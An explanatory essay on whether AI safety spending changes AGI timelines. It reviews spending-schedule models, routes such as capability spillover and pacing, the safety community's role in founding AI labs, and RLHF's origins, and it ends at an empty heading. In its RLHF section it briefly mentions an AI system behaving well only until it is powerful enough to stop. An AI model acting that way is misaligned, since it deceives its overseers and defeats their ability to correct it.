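# Does AI Safety Research Spending Change AI Timelines, and How Should It Be Modelled?

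## What does it mean for AI timelines to depend on safety spending?

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power used to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Foundations and governments fund some of it through grants, and AI companies fund some of it themselves. Whoever controls such a budget must decide how much to spend now and how much later. A foundation that waits can earn a return on its capital and may learn which research is worth paying for, but if it waits too long, advanced AI will arrive before the money has done any good. An AI company faces a similar choice with its chips and engineers, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot train a new model at the same time.

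People who model when to spend on AI safety usually start from a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and look for the best spending plan given that forecast, as Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer did. But the spending may itself change that date. A safety technique can also make models more capable in general, which brings the date forward. A convincing demonstration that a model is dangerous can lead a company or government to slow down, which pushes the date back. If either effect is large, a funder who assumes a fixed date will plan for the wrong one.

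### Fixed and movable arrival dates

AI timelines are probability distributions over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* considered AI that can do at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks in non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer to rely on automated researchers alone rather than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

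Timelines can be conveniently described by the arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that AGI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose the rate is 10 percent a year, regardless of safety spending. The expected wait is then 1/0.10, or 10 years. Now suppose that sustained safety research raises the rate to 11 percent. The expected wait falls to 1/0.11, or about 9.1 years, which is about 11 months sooner. The chance that AGI arrives within five years rises from 41 to 44 percent.

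The size of the effect depends on how long the change lasts. If the programme runs for a single year and the rate then returns to 10 percent, there is a 0.89 probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, in which case the expected wait from then is ten years again. The total expected wait is therefore 1 + 0.89 × 10 = 9.9 years, so the programme brings AGI forward by about five weeks on average.

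Timelines are exogenous when a modeller takes them as given, regardless of safety spending, and endogenous when the modeller lets safety spending change them. An exogenous arrival rate for AGI is a function λ(t) of the calendar date alone, while an endogenous one is λ(t, x), where x is total safety spending so far. The funder chooses a spending schedule, which sets how much of the budget to spend in each period. With exogenous timelines, the schedule affects only preparedness, meaning the stock of safety knowledge and influence available when AGI arrives. With endogenous timelines, it also affects how long there is to build that stock.

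The arrival rate is different from the catastrophe hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The two can move in opposite directions, since a research programme might bring AGI closer while making its arrival less dangerous. Much of the disagreement about safety spending is about how to weigh those effects against each other.

A forecast can also change when the underlying date does not. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, concluded after an 11-week visit by four of its researchers that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked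 out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward because it changed their beliefs about progress already under way. Endogenous timelines involve a change in the progress itself, which the report could also cause if it persuaded a company or a government to slow down.

After that report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them as also giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives an 80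 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a median date of 2050. A one-month shift would be a noticeable part of the time remaining under the first set of forecasts but a trivial part under the panel's.

### What goes into capability progress

Safety work could change AI timelines by affecting the main inputs companies use to make AI more capable: compute, algorithms, researchers, data and money from products.

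Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Companies use it to train models, test new methods and serve customers, and safety experiments draw on the same supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier. How much progress slows when compute moves from capability research to safety depends on the research elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of capability progress for a one percent change in capability research compute. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes an elasticity of one half, which means that a company that halves its capability research compute keeps about 71 percent of its pace. In Gan's scenario, the company would take 18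 months without any cut to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Halving its capability research compute adds 4.1 months. It would add about 7.5 months if the company's compute were not doubling every six months.

Algorithms are the methods that determine how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Safety researchers invent training methods too, and some of these improve models generally. Capability spillover is the progress in general AI capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect; many writers call it a capabilities externality. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this spillover is hard to separate out because most research will probably mix safety and capabilities. For one of its projections, it simply assumes that a company spending 25 percent of its compute on safety research gets as much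 capability progress from it as from spending another 5 percent on capabilities directly.

Researchers supply the ideas and judgment for AI research, and those trained on safety grants may later join capability teams. A company that assigns an engineer to safety also has one fewer for other work. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research too. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At OpenAI, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of AI processing a day by mid-August. Safety research can therefore also affect timelines by making models follow instructions more reliably, which makes them better research assistants.

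Data comes partly from customers. The AI Futures Project worries that companies under a compute limit could still advance by training on logs of customer use, and proposes that they agree not to do this. Safety teams also produce data, such as human judgments of which answers are acceptable.

Product revenue pays for all of this. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and expects such revenue to help the company secure a larger share of the world's compute. If safety work makes a product more trustworthy and customers buy more of it, some of the extra revenue will fund the next model.

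### Who pays for safety work, and how much

"Safety spending" often appears as a single sum, but it covers philanthropic research grants, spending on influence and policy, and developers' own safety staff and compute. These affect the arrival date in quite different ways.

Philanthropic research grants mainly fund people at universities and nonprofits, outside the large AI companies. These grants take little compute away from developers, but they can still affect developers' progress through published methods the developers adopt, people they later hire, or findings that alarm them.

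Spending on influence and policy pays for advocacy, drafting rules, and advising governments and companies. It is meant to influence decisions, and sometimes specifically to delay AI development. Pacing means deliberately moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. A funder who pays for work on pacing is trying to change timelines, so a model that treats timelines as exogenous omits much of the money's purpose. Some organisations belong partly in this category and partly in research. METR's measurements, for example, are research, but their largest effect so far has been on opinion.

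When a developer moves its own staff or compute into safety research, it takes them from capability research or from serving customers, unless they would otherwise have sat idle. This is the most direct link between safety spending and the arrival date, and also the one where safety and capability research are hardest to tell apart.

Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. Philanthropic safety spending comes from many separate donors and has no single set of accounts, but a rough comparison is enough here. A hypothetical philanthropic programme of $1 billion a year would equal about 0.1 percent of that capital spending and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute bill. Grants of that size are too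 small to change the arrival date through the computing power they could buy, so if they change it, they must do so through ideas, people or decisions.

Developers' budgets are closer to the scale at which spending affects timelines. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Gan, drawing on the company's registration statement, reports that its compute and infrastructure costs quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

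It is less clear how much of this goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the company's compute allocation in September 2026. The Business Times reported that, in a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the computing power behind research that AI itself carried out. If that week was typical, and if all the compute that did not serve paying customers went to research, safety compute cost Anthropic more than $200 million a quarter. That would put Anthropic's spending on safety compute in the same range as the billion-dollar philanthropic programme imagined above.

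The 6 percent figure deserves some caution because it covers one company and one week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. The company also classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This classification makes the figure a conservative estimate of safety effort, but it also excludes the work most likely to produce a capability spillover, which matters for timelines.

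Even so, the share is well below what several groups have promised or asked for. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests a legal minimum that would start at about 5 percent of a company's compute and could rise to 25 percent.

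The share of publications about safety is only a rough proxy for staff effort, but there is no better one. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Over the years, safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. However, posts and papers represent very different amounts of work, and the decline at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams publish more than they used to.

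### Routes from safety spending to the arrival date

Each route should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research or spending. If a safety team publishes a training method that a capability team elsewhere would have found a month later, the safety team has advanced that method by at most a month, however widely developers use it. Several routes can operate at once, and a single project can have some effects that shorten timelines and others that lengthen them.

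| Effect on the arrival date | Route | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | Capability spillover | Safety researchers find methods that also make models more capable |
| Sooner | More useful products | Customers buy more from a company whose models they trust, and the revenue buys compute |
| Sooner | Better AI research assistants | Companies hand more research to models that follow instructions reliably |
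| Sooner | Talent and attention | Safety programmes draw people into AI who later work on capabilities |
| Sooner | Fewer reasons to wait | Safety work solves a problem that would have held up development |
| Later | Diverted compute | Developers run safety experiments on chips that capability research would have used |
| Later | Diverted researchers | Skilled people work on safety who would otherwise have worked on capabilities |
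| Later | Evidence of danger | Findings lead companies to delay or restrict their models |
| Later | Pacing | Governments or companies agree to limit the speed of development |

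## How do models of safety spending work when timelines are fixed?

The standard models of safety spending leave out every route in that table. Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a detailed model of this kind, with around 40 adjustable inputs, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They wanted to know whether donors in the effective altruism movement, who then supplied much of the philanthropic money for AI safety, were spending it too slowly.

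In the model, a single funder controls all the money available for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. The funder aims to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Users can decide what "goes well" means, such as avoiding an existential catastrophe or building AGI aligned with human values.

### Money, research and influence

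The funder starts with stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I). Research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models that the funder's side could deploy. Influence is the degree of control over how AGI gets developed, whether through personal connections or through legislation. If u is yearly spending on research and w is yearly spending on influence, the stocks change at these rates:

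dM/dt = r(t)·M − u − w

dR/dt = u^η · R^α − δ·R

dI/dt = c(t) · w^η · I^α − δ·I

Money grows at the rate of return r and shrinks with spending. The exponent η sets how quickly returns to spending diminish within a year. A larger stock makes further progress cheaper if the exponent α is above zero and more expensive if α is below zero. A share δ of the stock becomes useless each year. The factor c(t) falls as more organisations compete to influence AI developers. Research and influence have separate values of η, α and δ. The table gives Cook's best guesses, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

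| Parameter | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6): doubling spending raises growth 1.23 times | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5): doubling spending raises growth 1.15 times |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 (−1.5 to 1): no effect on the price | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1): doubling the stock makes spending 1.23 times as productive |
| Yearly loss, δ | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.2): half is gone in 23 years | 0.25 (0.15 to 3): half is gone in 2.8 years |
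| Competition, c(t) | Not applicable | 1 in 2015, 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 |

The value of η for research has a large effect on the results. When η is 0.3, spending ten times as much in a year only doubles the research produced that year. A funder who spends $100 million a year for ten years therefore gets about five times as much research as one who spends $1 billion in a single year, which is a strong reason to spread spending out.

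Cook and Corlouer start with $4 billion and assume it grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 percent. The high initial rate reflects new donors joining the movement as well as investment returns. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of these estimates, "sometimes no more", so the precise outputs deserve little weight.

### From preparedness to success

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

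S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one stock substitutes for the other. Suppose the weights are equal and the funder has four units of research and one of influence. If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), preparedness is the average, 2.5. If neither is any use without the other (ρ approaching minus infinity), preparedness is 1, the smaller of the two. Cook and Corlouer choose ρ = 0.3, which gives about 2.1. They think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

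The probability of success, if AGI arrives at a given moment, is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that moment:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l·(S − S₀)))

Their technical description omits the reciprocal, which would give probabilities above one, but they clearly mean this logistic form. S₀ is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50 percent, and l is the steepness of the curve. Extra preparedness raises the chance of success a lot in the middle of the curve but only a little at either end.

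Cook and Corlouer describe three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022: 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The curve relating preparedness to the chance of success is also flatter when the problem is harder. With these inputs, the funder needs about 5 more units of preparedness to reach even odds in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

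Finally, the funder does not know when AGI will arrive, so the quantity to maximise is an average over possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−d·t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The density p(t) describes the funder's timelines. Cook and Corlouer fit a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, to two points the user supplies, such as a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060. The discount rate d is 2 percent a year and mainly reflects the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022.

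Spending can raise Q(t) but it cannot change p(t), which is what makes the timelines exogenous.

### Why shorter timelines raise early spending

Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a path over time, to search numerically for the best spending schedule, but their method does not always find it. The main forces are easier to see in a simplified case that has an exact solution.

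Suppose AGI has a constant arrival rate λ, the funder buys only research, and each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success. Research bought in year t is useful only if AGI has not arrived by then, so its value as seen from today falls at the rate λ + d. A dollar left invested until year t grows at the rate r. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent must do equal good in every year, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving money from one year to another. This means that u^(η − 1) · e^((r − λ − d)·t) must stay constant, so yearly spending has to change at the rate (r − λ − d)/(1 − η). The funder achieves this by spending a fixed share of the remaining capital each year:

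share = (λ + d − η·r) / (1 − η)

With d at 2 percent, η at 0.3 and r at 8.5 percent, the share is 6.4 percent at an arrival rate of 5 percent a year, 13.5 percent at a rate of 10 percent, and 27.8 percent at a rate of 20 percent. Shorter timelines raise early spending because money left unspent when AGI arrives has bought no preparedness, and a higher arrival rate makes this more likely in any given year.

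The S-shaped curve complicates this because a funder with little money may do best to save until it has enough to reach the steep part, while a rich funder can reach it immediately. Probably for this reason, slower growth in capital lowers the best early spending rate in the full model but raises it in the simplified formula.

The curve can also justify betting on a particular arrival date. Even a funder with short timelines should sometimes save in case AGI comes late, if success is very unlikely soon but a few decades of work could reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with long timelines should sometimes spend heavily now, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

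### How much to spend

The next table shows the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer would have the funder spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is the gain in U over spending 4 percent of capital every year, split equally between research and influence. Spending for two of the hard cases appears as a range because they give slightly different figures in different places.

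| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 6–8% (gain 5.9%) | 5–9% (gain 1.6%) |

All of these rates are above the 3 percent or less that Cook and Corlouer estimated donors were spending in 2022. Research and influence each get roughly half of the money. The gains are relative, so the absolute increases in U are smaller than the percentages may suggest. With default funding, U is about 0.32, and a 15 percent gain to that level is a rise from about 0.28. In their discussion, they put the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30 percent, but this conflicts with the 14.9 percent in their results.

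The best schedule does just 5 to 15 percent better than the simpler rule of spending only what the capital earns. That rule is already fairly aggressive in the model, since capital initially grows by 20 percent a year. The total amount of money matters much more than when it is spent: U falls to 0.09 with a tenth of the funds and rises to 0.67 with ten times as much.

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend quickly. An alarm that lets the funder spend 10 percent of the money over six months raises U by 36 percent, and one that allows 20 percent over a year raises it by 56 percent. Surprisingly, an alarm also increases the best spending rate before it goes off.

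We should be wary of these numbers because of how the model handles returns during the alarm. Cook and Corlouer expect last-minute research money to be less productive, so they lower the exponent η from 0.3 to 0.05. But whether a lower exponent makes money less productive depends on the units. For $100 million spent in a year, the change lowers the effect from 4.0 to 1.3 if spending is counted in millions of dollars, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 if spending is counted in billions. Cook and Corlouer count in millions, so the change goes in the direction they intended, but its size has no clear meaning.

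A month after publication, Cook added a Monte Carlo check. He drew nearly all the inputs at random many times and looked for a plan that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When he allowed one change of rate, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and about 6 percent afterwards. He used few samples and considered only simple plans, but the results suggest that someone who is unsure about most of the inputs should spend far less than 35 percent a year, though about twice the 4 percent baseline until 2030 if the rate can change later. Very high spending is best for someone who is confident that AGI is close and that the problem is hard.

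Cook and Corlouer's second model supports the same conclusion. In it, a community either builds capacity, such as skills and trust, or "crunches", using up capacity on work whose benefits are immediate but soon fade. The best crunch rate is 5 to 10 percent of capacity a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, and no more than about 3 percent if it is 2040 or 2050. These rates are low partly because the log-normal distribution gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few years.

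### Giving now or later

The independent researcher Michael Dickens had already asked a simpler version of the question. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, wanted to test the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending, because he did not trust intuition about compound growth. In his model, donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough, and both follow log-normal distributions. If the research falls short, everyone dies. If it is enough, the donors get value equal to the logarithm of whatever money they have left. They therefore maximise

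Σ p(t) · F(Z(t)) · log M(t)

where Z is total research spending so far, F is the probability that it is enough, and M is the remaining capital. F is S-shaped, like Cook and Corlouer's success curve. Timelines are again exogenous, since p(t) does not depend on Z.

Dickens found that spending should peak at about 3 percent a year if the median arrival date for AGI is around 2050. If the median is 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI has still not arrived.

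These rates are far below Cook and Corlouer's, in large part because Dickens's donors value money left over after AGI and Cook and Corlouer's funder does not. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and donors spent much more each decade, sometimes their entire budget at once. William Kiely argued in a comment on the post that the earlier version was more sensible because leftover money is trivial next to the value of humanity surviving. Dickens kept the newer version because he considered it a harder test, showing that even donors with other uses for their money should spend faster when timelines are shorter.

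Dickens returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) to plan his own giving. He starts from the rule of thumb that a donor should give equal amounts every year until AI transforms the world. A donor certain this would happen in five years would give 20 percent of their starting wealth each year, and one certain it would take ten years would give 10 percent. A donor who considers the two equally likely puts half the money into each plan, and so gives 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution, the share to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every arrival year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability of arrival in year t. If the median arrival time is seven years, the donor gives about 20 percent in the first year and less each year after that.

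This is simple enough to work out in a spreadsheet, but it ignores investment returns and assumes that equal giving is right to begin with. The three models agree on the direction of the effect, which is more informative than any of their percentages.

### What a better forecast is worth

If the best schedule depends so much on timelines, a funder might want to pay for better forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the earlier model to estimate how much better forecasts would help. He took two forecasts, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, and calculated how much a funder who firmly believes the wrong one would gain by learning the right one and changing plans.

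In his summary, Cook puts the gain at about 40 percent for a funder who moves from medium to short timelines and about 20 percent for one who moves from short to medium, but his detailed results reverse the order. If the short forecast is right, switching from the medium plan to the short one raises U from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20 percent. If the medium forecast is right, switching from the short plan to the medium one raises U from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35 percent. The detailed results are probably right, since Cook also writes that the biggest gains go to people who are highly confident in short timelines but mistaken. This also makes intuitive sense, because a funder who has saved too much can still spend the money if AGI has not arrived, while one who has spent too much cannot get it back.

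If a funder's confidence in the short forecast changes by less than 10 percentage points, revising the spending schedule has little or no benefit. Raising that confidence from 40 to 60 percent also makes very little difference.

Cook's calculation treats the arrival date as unknown but unaffected by spending. If spending could shift the date, a forecaster would have to know the funder's plans before forecasting it.

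### Inputs that events have overtaken

Several of the 2022 inputs are now badly out of date. In October 2022 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2040, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2030 to 2072. By 2026 the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In the simplified formula above, cutting the median time to AGI from 18 years to four raises the best spending rate from about 5 percent of capital a year to about 24 percent.

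The starting money has changed even more. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as effective altruist wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees now hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets between them, according to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, reported by TNW. Much of this will never go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts that about $6.8 billion a year will go to safety in a strict sense, which would still be more each year than all the money in the 2022 model.

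Spending has also grown. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Now called Coefficient Giving, it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025 and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, lists amounts for 13 AI safety funders that total about $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. That is more than 35 percent of the $4 billion in the 2022 model, but only 0.5 percent of the new $370 billion. Whether donors are still spending too slowly therefore depends largely on how much of the new wealth counts as safety money.

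The most contested input is now the rate of return. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors who take advanced AI seriously should expect their investments to grow 10 to 100 times. They would save most of the money for the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, because donors could then hire huge numbers of AI workers. They also reject the assumption that money becomes useless once AGI arrives.

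Under the simplified formula with a median wait of four years, the best spending rate would fall from 24 percent to about 3 percent a year if capital grew tenfold over those years. If capital grew a hundredfold, the funder should not spend anything yet.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replies that most future donors to AI causes already hold AI investments, so their money will grow just as fast. If a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding, growth that every donor gets is no reason to wait. In the formula, this amounts to subtracting the growth rate of other donors' funds from r. She and her colleagues think a large donor should give away 30 to 50 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029, while MacAskill suggested 5 percent in a draft.

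The single-funder assumption also leaves out donors' expectations about each other. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Dickens's 2026 post, said that his giving depends heavily on his expectation that others will give more. A donor in that position has to predict how others will act and perhaps how they will respond, which is harder than choosing one schedule for everybody.

### What the model leaves out

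Cook and Corlouer list the independence assumption among their model's main limitations. They accept that some interventions, such as policies to slow capabilities work, might delay AGI, and say that their model does not account for this. The omission is most noticeable for influence, which they define to include passing policy. If the funder helps to pass a law that slows AI development, the model counts the influence towards preparedness but adds no extra time to prepare.

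They suggest two ways to fix this. The simpler one is to make the fire alarm last longer when the funder has more influence, which they expect would shift spending towards influence. The harder one is to replace p(t) with p(t, I(t)), so that more influence makes AGI arrive later. In practice, the second version would need to depend on the whole history of influence, because the chance that AGI arrives in 2035 depends on whether anyone has already built it, which in turn depends on how much influence the funder had in every earlier year.

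Cook and Corlouer did not build either version. They expected the funder's ability to delay AGI to be too small to change the results much, particularly if AGI is coming soon, but they were less sure of this for long timelines. That difference is plausible, since new policies take years to pass and would have more time to work if AGI is further away. But their view is a judgment rather than a result, and they did not estimate how large a delay would have to be to matter.

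In Cook's extension, small changes in the timeline forecast hardly alter the best spending schedule. This result doesn't justify assuming fixed timelines, because a delay that the funder causes is different from a change in the forecast. The delay is one of the benefits of spending, so it gives the funder a new reason to spend.

Another limitation is that the model does not let safety research and AI capabilities affect each other. Cook and Corlouer note that more capable AI could speed up safety research, and that spending large sums on AI risk could draw attention to AI and increase investment in capabilities. A user can roughly represent the first effect by making research cheaper over time or by raising the returns to research during the fire alarm. The model has no setting for the second effect. Cook and Corlouer expected this limitation to make little difference on balance, but again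 gave no calculation.

Using p(t, I(t)) would let influence change the arrival date, but it would still miss any capability spillover from research. Including that spillover would require the arrival date to depend on R as well.

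## How could safety research bring advanced AI sooner?

To build a model in which safety research can bring AGI forward, we need to know how a safety project could speed up progress and when it wouldn't.

### Routes to an earlier date

The most direct route is capability spillover. For example, a training method for controlling a model might also make it better at most tasks. Spillover brings AGI forward only if capability researchers would not have found something equally good at about the same time.

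Safety work can also speed up progress without making a model smarter, by increasing sales and attracting outside investors. This happens only if unreliability was holding sales back and enough of the new money goes into capability research.

Third, safety work could remove a developer's reason to wait. Suppose a developer will release a system only if its staff put the chance of catastrophe below 5 percent, and they currently put it at 20 percent. Safety researchers bring the risk down to 4 percent, and the developer releases the system. If the developer would otherwise have held it back for good, the research has raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 4 percent, even though the system is much safer. The release also brings AGI closer, because it produces revenue, data and help with further research. But if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous system and now uses the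 safer method, the same research has cut the risk from 20 percent to 4 percent.

This argument is strongest when safety researchers fix the visible faults and miss the hidden ones, because the developer's estimate of the risk then falls further than the risk itself. It is also stronger when the developer's threshold for acceptable risk is too lax. A company that keeps most of the profit and bears little of the harm will probably accept more risk than the public would.

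Safety grants can also speed up AI progress by teaching machine learning to people who later join a capability team or start a company. The grant speeds up progress only if the person would not have entered AI anyway, and only to the extent that they do better work than whoever would have filled the job.

Finally, warnings about powerful AI can attract people who want to build it. Anyone who argues that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells investors and engineers how valuable it might be. The warning backfires if listeners believe AI could be that powerful but not that it would be dangerous, or if they believe both and decide they would build it more safely than anyone else.

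### The safety community and the leading companies

The history of the leading AI companies is the main evidence for the last two routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously. He helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited him as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI. Hagey also links OpenAI's origins to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

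Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where one of them, Dario Amodei, had pushed to scale up models quickly, although many researchers there doubted that this would work and some wanted to go more gradually. They founded Anthropic as a safety-focused company, and it went on to build frontier models too. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares the people who saw early what AI might become with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard at first kept the idea secret and urged colleagues to do the same, whereas the people who first worried about superintelligent AI wrote about it in public.

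Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many of these people write, thinks the community's ideas and members played a substantial part in founding all three companies and had a large counterfactual effect on timelines. He would feel better about a world without the three companies, though he is quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted these remarks in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), agreed that the influence was remarkable, and congratulated the people responsible. Both accept that the acceleration happened, but they disagree about whether it was bad.

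The stories establish influence, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without it. Altman might have started an AI company without reading Yudkowsky, and DeepMind's founders might have found another investor a few months later. If we blame the safety community for the companies, we should also credit it with the safety teams inside them and with much of the wider concern about catastrophic risk.

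The effect of similar work today is probably smaller. When very few people took AGI seriously, persuading one founder or funder could lead to a company starting years earlier than it otherwise would have. Now that the industry is so large, persuading one more person adds much less to it.

### How RLHF began as safety research

People have debated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in more detail than any other case. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called a reward. For many tasks, such as tidying a table, nobody knows how to write down the right score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn the score from human choices instead.

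They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network called a reward model then learned to predict the answers, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r(A) is the total reward that the network assigns to clip A. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent. The system practised earning as much predicted reward as possible while contractors went on comparing new clips. It learned new behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human feedback.

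Christiano and colleagues presented this as a step towards solving misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people want. Paul Christiano explained the longer plan in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected problems with this, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. He wanted to work on fixes, such as having AI systems help the human judges.

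Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in fixing its flaws. He developed the basic version to show that it could work and to give the fixes something to build on. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and in 2018 started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano later took over the team. By the time he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of the team's members were already putting the results into products.

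### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

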